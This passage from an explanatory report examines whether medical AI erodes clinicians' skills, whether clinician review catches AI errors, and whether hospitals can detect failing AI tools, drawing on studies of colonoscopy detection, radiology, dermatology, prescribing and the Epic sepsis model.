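The study was also too small to exclude a meaningful loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Of the seven less experienced doctors, three did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The seven were also still learning, and ordinary improvement over two years could hide some damage from the AI.

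The Japanese study is harder to reconcile with the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the centre's endoscopy rooms had AI. They matched patients and compared 2,356 colonoscopies done with AI to 2,356 done without it. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years, and doctors who started with high detection rates got better.

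These doctors, like the Polish ones, worked with AI on some patients and without it on others over the same period, so Pedersen and colleagues' explanation for their own result does not apply here. Doctors' attention may dip in the first few months and then recover. The Polish fall may also have had little to do with AI. Or the Japanese doctors may have been improving for other reasons, as people tend to over three years, with that improvement masking a loss.

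*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial is not a reliable guide to the disagreement, however, because it says the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when all 19 were veterans.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese data found more large adenomas and more cancers when they worked without AI. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues write that there were only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. Because the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, Okumura and colleagues doubt that AI affected whether doctors saw them, and think the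 two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. This sounds plausible, but if the matching left a difference large enough to almost double the number of cancers, other comparisons between the two groups are less reliable too.

On this evidence, a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists looks unlikely, but a lapse in vigilance among doctors who switch between working with and without AI is still quite possible. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work one period with AI and one without it, in random order.

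### Clinicians' own accounts

Planning radiation treatment for cancer is a more elaborate task than finding polyps, which is narrow and visual. Specialists called dosimetrists work out how to give a tumour enough radiation while sparing the healthy organs around it, and a doctor and a physicist help settle the plan. Often several plans are acceptable. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study at a five-site North American hospital system that had just brought in commercial AI software to draft these plans. The researchers ran 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. The 42 participants included 15 doctors, 12 physicists and seven dosimetrists.

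With the AI software, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better. But the researchers also saw people's habits change. One dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped after one or two, because the AI's plan looked good enough. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

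During one workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of" dosimetrists to make a plan from scratch without the AI. They managed it, but it took them longer than it used to and they felt uncomfortable. One participant said it was as if they had "unlearned some optimizations". (The paper's labels identify the speaker as a physicist, which gives some idea of how informal the exercise was.)

This exercise is the closest the study comes to testing unassisted performance, but it is a weak test. Ehsan and colleagues don't report how long planning took, either in the exercise or before the AI arrived, or whether the plans were any worse. There was no comparison group. Partway through the year, they also added a feature to the software that showed staff who had made earlier decisions and why, so participants were not using the AI just as it was sold. People who are used to fast software may also overestimate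 how fast they worked without it.

Even if staff remember how to plan treatments without AI, they may work too slowly for their department to treat everyone on its list. One dosimetrist said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload if the hospital took the software away.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of US healthcare workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing their skills through over-reliance on AI. In the American Medical Association's survey a few months earlier, the comparable figure for physicians was only 28%, so the result seems to depend heavily on how the question is worded. Even the higher figure shows only that clinicians are worried, not that they have lost skills.

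### Learning with the answer on the screen

Ehsan and colleagues noticed that experienced staff seemed to know when to distrust the software. One senior doctor ignored its plan altogether for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it too much, even in complex cases. The researchers think skill erosion probably affects people who had little practice before the AI arrived. These people have little skill to erode, so their risk is more accurately called never-skilling.

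A trainee reading a chest X-ray on her own has to decide where to look and commit to an answer. If a senior colleague then shows her the collapsed edge of a lung that she missed behind the collarbone, she is embarrassed, and for the next few months she checks behind every collarbone. Suppose instead that AI has already outlined the collapsed lung when she opens the image. She agrees with the outline and writes a correct report. The patient is better off, but the trainee has had no practice in searching, and neither she nor her supervisor has found out that she would have missed the collapse without AI.

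Pedersen and colleagues cite research finding that trainees need 325 colonoscopies in male patients and 539 in female patients to detect adenomas adequately. If the software does much of the searching, a trainee could complete several hundred colonoscopies with far less practice at finding adenomas than someone who did the same number without it.

Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter warned about never-skilling in the medical journal JAMA on 14 October 2026. According to Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news summary of their article, they say that young doctors who depend on algorithms too early may not develop independent clinical skills. They want medical schools and hospitals to train doctors both with and without AI, and to teach them to check its suggestions.

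*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments with medical trainees, conducted at a hospital in Brescia, Italy. Eight radiology residents scored 150 chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients for lung damage, on a scale from 0 to 18. Each resident scored 50 images without AI, 50 with the AI's score available on request, and 50 with it always displayed. When they had the choice, they asked for the AI's score 70% of the time. With AI they made smaller errors, and a standard measure of agreement between them rose from 0.67 to 0.81.

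The researchers present this as support for using AI in training, but they did not retest the residents without AI afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that residents score X-rays better with AI, but not whether they learned from it. The images also differed between the three conditions, although the researchers balanced the sets for severity and difficulty.

The study did measure how far the residents followed the AI when it was wrong. The hospital's experts regarded an error of up to two points as acceptable. When the AI's error was a little larger than that, the residents' errors grew roughly in step with it. When the AI was wrong by more than three points, the residents followed it less closely, and the first-years resisted its errors at least as well as the third-years.

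Savardi and colleagues call this resilience, which is true in a sense. But in those cases of serious AI error, the residents' scores were still off by an average of 2.75 points when the AI's score was always visible and 2.88 when they could ask for it, both outside the range the experts accepted. The residents could tell that something was badly wrong, but they often could not supply the right answer. They were most easily misled by errors of moderate size, which are harder to notice.

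A better test of learning comes from outside medicine. Lenharo reports that Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half, chosen at random, also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learnt, the engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when checking an AI's work.

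The coding experiment was randomised and measured what people had learnt rather than what they had produced, so it is stronger evidence about learning than the radiology study. But it involved a single short task, and writing code differs from treating patients. The comparison with medicine is probably closer for some tools than for others. A language-model assistant can suggest a diagnosis and explain the reasoning, much as a coding assistant can write the whole answer. Polyp-detection software only marks possible growths on a screen, and the doctor still has to steer the camera, judge the growth and remove it.

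The Norwegian trainees found more polyps while they had AI, but only as many as before without it afterwards. They had not learnt to find more on their own, but they had not become worse either. All of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, so they had learnt the basics without AI. The results are therefore weak evidence about doctors who have had AI since the first day of training.

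Some evidence suggests that AI can instead help trainees learn. Okumura and colleagues cite a 2025 retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which reported that trainees who used detection software in their initial training did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. Such software can teach trainees by pointing out polyps they missed. Savardi and colleagues argue that AI can also help teach radiology residents, since senior doctors are often too busy to go through each image with them. Most residents in their study said they had consulted the AI for feedback or a second opinion, and the residents preferred to see its score after forming their own view.

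That preference may matter more than whether a trainee uses AI at all. A resident who scores the X-ray before looking at the AI's answer still has to search the image and commit to a judgment. She then gets a correction within seconds, when she might otherwise have waited until the afternoon or not had one. The correction only helps if the AI is right, or if somebody is there to point out when it isn't.

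Older technologies also give some grounds for optimism. Margondai and colleagues describe two reviews, one of 79 classroom studies and one of 54, which found that calculators improved students' skills. They suggest that AI might be different because a student using a calculator still has to work out what to calculate, while generative AI can do the thinking as well. They treat this as a hypothesis, which seems fair for medical training.

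### Why a training gap can stay hidden

If never-skilling does happen, hospitals may not notice it for a long time. Most senior doctors who work with AI today trained without it, as the 19 Polish endoscopists did, and many of those endoscopists will probably retire within the next 15 years. Until then, they can take over when the AI fails and correct younger colleagues' mistakes, so their departments will seem to be coping well.

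A simple calculation illustrates the delay. In a hypothetical group of 30 endoscopists, each works for 30 years, and every year a newcomer who trained with AI replaces one who retires. Without AI, the older doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients and the newcomers in only 20%. This ten-point gap is invented, and nobody has measured a real one. Two doctors, chosen at random, are on duty each day.

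| Years since training changed | Doctors who trained with AI | Average detection without AI | Chance that both doctors on duty trained with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 of 30 | 28.3% | 2% |
| 10 | 10 of 30 | 26.7% | 10% |
| 20 | 20 of 30 | 23.3% | 44% |
| 30 | 30 of 30 | 20.0% | 100% |

After ten years the average has fallen by 3.3 points. The Polish study had a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, so a study of that size could easily miss a drop this small. The department probably wouldn't be looking for one anyway, because its routine figures come from colonoscopies done with AI, and those figures could be excellent. If the AI went down in the tenth year, at least one doctor on duty would usually have trained without it. By the twentieth year, almost half of outages would happen when no such doctor was on duty.

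By then the problem would be slow to fix. The ten doctors who still had the skill would have to teach it to the two-thirds who had never learned it, and those ten would also be the nearest to retirement.

An editorial quoted in the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* warns that detection software could become a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until the software is removed. An assessor who sees a trainee work only with AI is assessing their combined performance.

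Some doctors think medicine has been through a similar change before without lasting harm. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open a patient's abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because they can deal with many of those complications using the newer techniques.

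He may be right about some uses of AI. If the software becomes reliable enough, and a hospital has a second, independent system to fall back on, much of what trainees now learn could fall out of use, as the large incision did. But his surgeons could watch their instruments and see when an operation was going badly. A doctor who has never learnt to read a scan without AI may not be able to tell when the AI has misread it.

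## Can the clinician reviewing an AI output catch its mistakes?

Clinicians catch some of an AI tool's mistakes and miss many others, including some they would have avoided working alone. Health systems still rely heavily on clinician review. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before acting on them. This safeguard probably weakens as the AI gets better, because people look less carefully for mistakes they rarely find.

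### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information about the case from a source other than the AI. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) give the example of software that classifies a patient as fit to go home with physiotherapy, although she can hardly walk and lives up several flights of stairs. A nurse who has talked to her may know about the stairs, but a doctor who reads only the software's summary will not.

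Review also takes time. *For the record*, an overview of research on ambient scribes, cites simulations in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing drafts, which would reduce any time the scribe saved.

The clinician must also know enough to judge the output, and be able to reject it without taking on extra work or legal risk. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan, but the AI flags it as highly suspicious. If she goes along with the AI, the patient may have a needless biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision, and she may be liable if the AI turns out to be right, so agreeing is easier even when she thinks the cyst is harmless.

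Janhonen and colleagues argue that "decision support" is really decision substitution when no clinician would have time to weigh the information the software used. In that case, the doctor still signs off on the decision but has not made it herself.

### Automation bias and declining vigilance

Reviewers miss errors in at least two ways. One is automation bias, where a clinician gives the AI's output too much weight relative to other evidence. For example, a radiologist notices a ragged edge on a lump but dismisses her suspicion because the AI has called the lump benign. Another is declining vigilance, where she stops examining the edges closely after several hundred correct outputs and misses a ragged one.

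AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, links declining vigilance particularly to reliable systems, where clinicians may gradually stop watching for the AI's rare errors. Automation bias, by contrast, can occur the first time someone uses a tool.

Automation bias and inattention call for different remedies. Asking a radiologist to record her own opinion before she sees the AI's should help with automation bias, but it will do little if she has stopped paying attention. Researchers have also studied inattention less. Most experiments last an hour or two and contain plenty of errors, so they test automation bias reasonably well but are a poor guide to what happens after a year with a tool that is nearly always right.

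### Experiments with wrong advice

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked radiologists to grade mammograms using software that sometimes gave deliberately wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports that readers were right about 80% of the time when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among the most experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats simulated reading experiments like this one as evidence that needs confirming, because readers may behave differently with real patients.

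Newer trials use language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes between June and August 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Every doctor could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, but a randomly chosen half received recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for doctors with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

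The average loss was 14 points, but it was probably larger on the altered cases, where the AI's advice was wrong. If the planted errors did no damage in the other three cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

The comparison group had error-free AI, so the trial can't show whether doctors did worse with bad advice than they would have with none. Other experiments suggest that they do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy well below the unassisted level. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice cut accuracy on a professional dermatology task from 51.0% to 43.9%. That drop is fairly small, but the participants generally made little use of the AI's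 advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they followed it only about a tenth of the time.

Errors planted by researchers may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, therefore used mistakes their system actually made. Forty-six dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

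The published counts also make it possible to work out what happened in each combination of right and wrong answers:

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Number of decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The doctors reached the right answer in about a third (31) of the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong. In almost half of the 92, they had not known the answer either, so they had little chance of correcting the AI. But they more often went wrong by rejecting good advice (61 decisions) than by giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one (17). The AI alone would have scored 87.5%, better than the doctors did with its help.

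In pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the proportion was above 25%. Correct advice led them to fix a wrong judgement 29 times. Time pressure did not make changes from right to wrong more common, but it appeared to make the resulting estimates worse.

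*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). It attributes 12 of these strictly to pathologists adopting a wrong AI answer. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so those 12 are a tenth of the times it could have misled them. This is still a good result, but it shows why a low rate of harm across all cases is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch the AI's errors.

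### Experience, explanations and warnings

Experience usually helps clinicians resist wrong AI advice. The most experienced mammography readers resisted it better than novices did, but still got more than half of the cases with wrong advice wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, found that those with more training were markedly better protected. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable.

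Senior clinicians can't rely on experience to protect them, however. Janhonen and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised crossover study in which clinicians at every level of expertise were vulnerable to misleading AI advice. Such advice was associated with nearly half of the errors they made while using the AI, yet those interviewed denied that it had misled them. If reviewers don't notice when the AI sways them, their own accounts of how carefully they check are unreliable. Whatever protection experience does give will shrink if trainees never acquire the skill themselves.

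Explanations of an AI's output have not reliably helped clinicians catch its mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

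Citations seem to have a similar effect. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and the study did not randomly assign doctors to see convincing citations, so those who were already unsure may have been readier both to find a source convincing and to change their minds. Checking whether a source supports the AI's answer is part of careful review, but it can still lead a doctor to abandon a correct answer.

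General warnings don't seem to be enough to help clinicians catch an AI system's mistakes. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The Pakistani doctors' 20 hours of training did not prevent errors either, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training reduced them.

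A warning about the particular case may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 doctors trained in AI who could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

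This is the most encouraging result so far, but the ratings that helped doctors judge when to doubt the AI came from three other language models. Such ratings should work well for errors that researchers insert on purpose, since other models are unlikely to make the same ones. They would work less well for a mistake that all the models make.

### An example with 1,000 cases

If reviewers become less watchful as the AI improves, patients can gain from the better AI and still be more exposed if it later gets worse. Suppose an AI tool assesses 1,000 cases and a clinician reviews every output:

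| Situation | AI errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre AI, watchful reviewers | 100 | 70% | 30 |
| Good AI, less watchful reviewers | 10 | 30% | 7 |
| The good AI slips back, reviewers don't adjust | 100 | 30% | 70 |

All of these numbers are invented. In this example, replacing the mediocre AI with the good one helps patients because reviewers miss 7 errors instead of 30, even though they catch a much smaller share. If a software update or a change in patients then makes the new AI as bad as the old one, the reviewers miss 70. The new arrangement is worse than the original once the AI's error rate passes about 4.3%.

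The most questionable assumption is that reviewers would not adjust. While the AI is good, a doctor who reviews 100 outputs a week receives about one error a week and catches one about every three weeks. After the AI gets worse, she receives ten a week and catches three, which might well make her suspicious. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* offers some support for the idea that reviewers would adjust. When the quality of AI advice dropped partway through an experimental task that involved choosing moves, people's performance fell sharply and then partly recovered. Nobody knows whether staff on a ward or in a reading room would recover as quickly, particularly if the errors were subtle and no one told them when they had missed one.

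To do this calculation for a real tool, a hospital would have to measure how often the tool is wrong on the hospital's own patients, what share of those errors reviewers catch in ordinary work, and how that share changes with the error rate. It would also need to know how serious the missed errors are, because 7 missed cancers are worse than 30 misspelt drug names.

Reviewers also introduce errors when they overturn correct outputs. With the good AI, they catch only 3 errors, while 990 outputs are correct. If they overturn even 1% of the correct outputs, they add about 10 errors, and the patients would be better off without the review.

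### Price's argument for AI that is safe without a reviewer

W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks health systems often set clinicians up to fail. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) writes that regulators and accreditation bodies can check a tool centrally and hospitals can check it locally, but both leave much of the work to the clinician seeing the patient. That clinician usually has little time and may have had no training in how AI fails.

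Some failures are also very hard for the reviewing clinician to see. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes Price's example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learnt to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. A doctor looking at one X-ray has little chance of discovering this. The institution has to compare results across many patients to find it.

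Price also objects that an expert may not be available to check the output. In an interview with Michigan Law, he imagines a tool that does the work of an ophthalmologist but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers. Such a tool is of little use in a town with no ophthalmologist, where it could have done the most good.

For now, Price wants hospitals to tell clinicians exactly what their role is, since explaining a result kindly to a patient and checking whether it is accurate are different jobs. In the longer term, he wants developers to design some AI to work safely with little clinical oversight, and regulators to test it under those conditions. Experts would then audit random samples of its outputs.

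A tool of this kind already exists for diabetic eye disease. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which no specialist checked the autonomous system's readings at the point of care. The system detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Because the trial tested the system the way clinics would use it, a clinic knows roughly how accurate it will be. A hospital that relies on reviewers to correct a weaker tool seldom has a comparable figure for the accuracy of the tool and reviewer together.

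### The case for keeping review

Review works in some settings. *For the record* cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, though clinicians were worse at noticing what a draft had left out. These results may not hold for today's ambient scribes. *From authoring to editing* points out that published studies of scribes have mostly measured time and workload and have not checked whether doctors catch the errors.

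People do not always defer to a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, when the first reading was wrong, radiologists acting as second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if that reading came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

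*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* checked for signs that doctors in a real-world trial were copying the chatbot's assessment, and found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the assessment and those who did not. This is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show how the doctors would have responded to a seriously wrong assessment.

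Reviewers seem most useful when they have information the AI lacks, as the Copenhagen radiologists did when they had a woman's earlier mammograms for comparison. A tired reviewer who works from the same image as the AI and reads it less accurately may add little or even do harm.

Review also protects patients if the AI's performance declines. In the 1,000-case example, if reviewers never overturned a correct output, removing them would add only 3 errors while the AI performed well, but 30 if its performance slipped back. A health system that follows Price's advice therefore needs another way to detect the decline, and his random audits would have to be frequent enough to find it before many patients were harmed.

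### Liability and the power to say no

Many doctors want the final say over AI and worry about being blamed for how they use it. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), Mansi and Riedl write that physicians are, and feel, legally responsible for what happens to their patients when AI is involved. Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, calls the burden on them "immense, almost superhuman" in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). His co-author Shefali Patil argues in *Medical Economics* that AI is shifting liability onto physicians, who must interpret technology that even its makers can't fully explain.

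In a survey by Sermo, an online network for doctors, 99% of respondents said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

Prescribing is a practical test of clinician review, because Utah is piloting an AI agent that handles renewals for 192 drugs. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians with prescribing rights about AI that prescribes without a clinician signing off each decision. No more than 5% supported this for new prescriptions of any kind. For renewals of low-risk drugs, support reached 23.5% if the patient's condition was uncomplicated and 14% if it was complex. The sample came from institutional email lists, so it may not represent prescribers in general, but the opposition is too strong to be explained by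 sampling alone.

Most of these clinicians would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the AI stopped and passed low-confidence cases to a person. They preferred to see the competing options when a case was truly ambiguous. When confidence was low because the AI had too little data on similar patients, they leaned towards seeing no recommendation, which would also avoid biasing them.

The clinicians applied the same logic to blame. In hypothetical cases that ended badly, they held health systems, regulators and AI companies more responsible than individuals, but accepted more responsibility when the AI had passed the case to them for review. This seems fair, because doctors can only block a prescription if they see it first.

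It would also help clinicians stay vigilant, because they would review fewer cases and have a reason to look hard at each one. But the arrangement depends on the AI identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong, and LaRocco and colleagues note that language models tend to be overconfident. If the AI produced a wrong prescription with high confidence, the prescription would go to the patient without a clinician reviewing it.

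## Can a hospital tell that an AI tool has started to fail?

Hospitals often can't tell that an AI tool has started to fail, or can't tell for a long time. They have discovered some silent failures only by luck, years after the failures began. Using the tool also makes some of the evidence that would show whether it still works unreliable. If the disease is rare, even a careful hospital may need years to collect enough cases to be sure.

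### How a working tool goes wrong

The University of Pennsylvania's health system uses an algorithm to predict which cancer patients are likely to die soon and prompt their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* reports that the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the covid-19 pandemic. Ravi Parikh, who led the 2022 study of the decline, said the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy. A routine technical check found the problem, but only after many patients had missed out.

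This is an example of drift, which is usually gradual. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that followed four models across 1.83 million records for two and a half years and found a slow decline, most noticeable at one year.

Other failures begin on a particular day, such as when a laboratory changes how it labels or reports a blood test, or when a supplier updates the model or a program that feeds it data.

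*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) describes decline in AI tools over time as a risk, not an inevitability. It warns against misreading a study in which 91% of 128 pairings of models and datasets got worse. Those pairings came from many fields, so the figure does not mean that 91% of clinical tools will fail.

Individual clinicians seldom see enough cases to notice a decline in an AI tool's accuracy. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 25 of which show cancer. If her AI tool catches 90% of cancers, it misses two or three a year. If it slips to 80%, it misses five. She would have to notice two or three extra misses in a year. She might hear of some only when a woman came back with a lump, and never hear of others because the woman went to another hospital. Ms Lawday, the quality leader in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI brings new risk to clinical decision support tools, quality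 leader warns*, makes the same point about risk scores. She says clinicians may see a gradual loss of reliability but no clear failure.

### The alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Some of the best-documented silent failures involved software much simpler than AI. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an investigation of four faulty alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, all of them plain rules written by people. One reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that commonly affects the thyroid, for at least a year and had not had the test in the past year.

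In November 2009, the record system's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder rule, which still searched for 40. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so doctors continued to get reminders about them, but not about patients who started it later. This made no difference for the first year, because the rule only covered patients who had taken the drug for at least a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

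Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, more than three years after the code changed. He was demonstrating the alert to outsiders, and it failed to appear for test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed it the next day. The alert had appeared 23,519 times over the period, about 9,774 fewer than the researchers' model predicted. The number of patients affected was probably smaller, since one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

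The researchers then graphed how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared. They immediately noticed that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011, although Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. The official change log showed no edits to the reminder's rule since 2006. The system's automatic log was faulty, so the researchers had to get old backup tapes restored.

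The tapes showed that somebody had added two conditions to the rule, about the child's sex and smoking status, without specifying which answers should count. The computer therefore treated both conditions as false for every child. The alert did not appear for 850 days, during which doctors should have seen it about 177,000 times. Somebody later removed the two conditions, again without recording the change, and the alert resumed.

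The other two malfunctions at the Brigham produced too many alerts, and users complained almost at once. After one software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with reminders to order a mammogram and a Pap smear. Doctors could easily see that these reminders were wrong, but a missing reminder is harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction of this kind. Twenty-four had learnt of malfunctions from users, but only six from reports on how the alerts were performing. None was totally confident that their hospital's procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The survey was small and unrepresentative, but it suggests that hospitals were relying on users, the people least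 able to notice a missing alert. Even when users knew of a malfunction, safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of it.

These were hand-written rules, so they are evidence about AI only by analogy. The analogy seems close, because a machine-learning model uses the same codes from the same record system. If anything, a model's failure should be harder to trace. An engineer who opened the amiodarone rule could see the outdated number 40 in it, whereas a model may still produce a plausible score when its input has a blank where a drug should be.

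Hospitals have become more systematic since then. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes organisations working to govern and maintain their growing number of alerts. But it reports that similar malfunctions still occur across health care organisations, and that the causes include changes in policy, workflow and software.

### The Epic sepsis model

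The Epic sepsis model shows that hundreds of hospitals can run a weak AI tool without noticing. Nobody has shown that it broke or got worse, as the Brigham alerts did, and it may never have worked well in many of the hospitals that installed it.

Epic released the model in 2018. It calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Researchers usually summarise such a model's accuracy by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1.0, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Epic's own studies at three sites put the model's AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

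*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while flagging 18% of all patients. These counts imply that about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

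Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes alone and was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. This makes sepsis tools hard for hospitals to check, because a hospital has to decide who had sepsis before it can count the cases the tool missed.

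The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients and found an AUC of 0.65. Accuracy also varied a lot between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients who had cancer or several conditions at once, so it was weakest in some of the hospitals that most needed it.

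Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. This is a large improvement, but the test left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. Those patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

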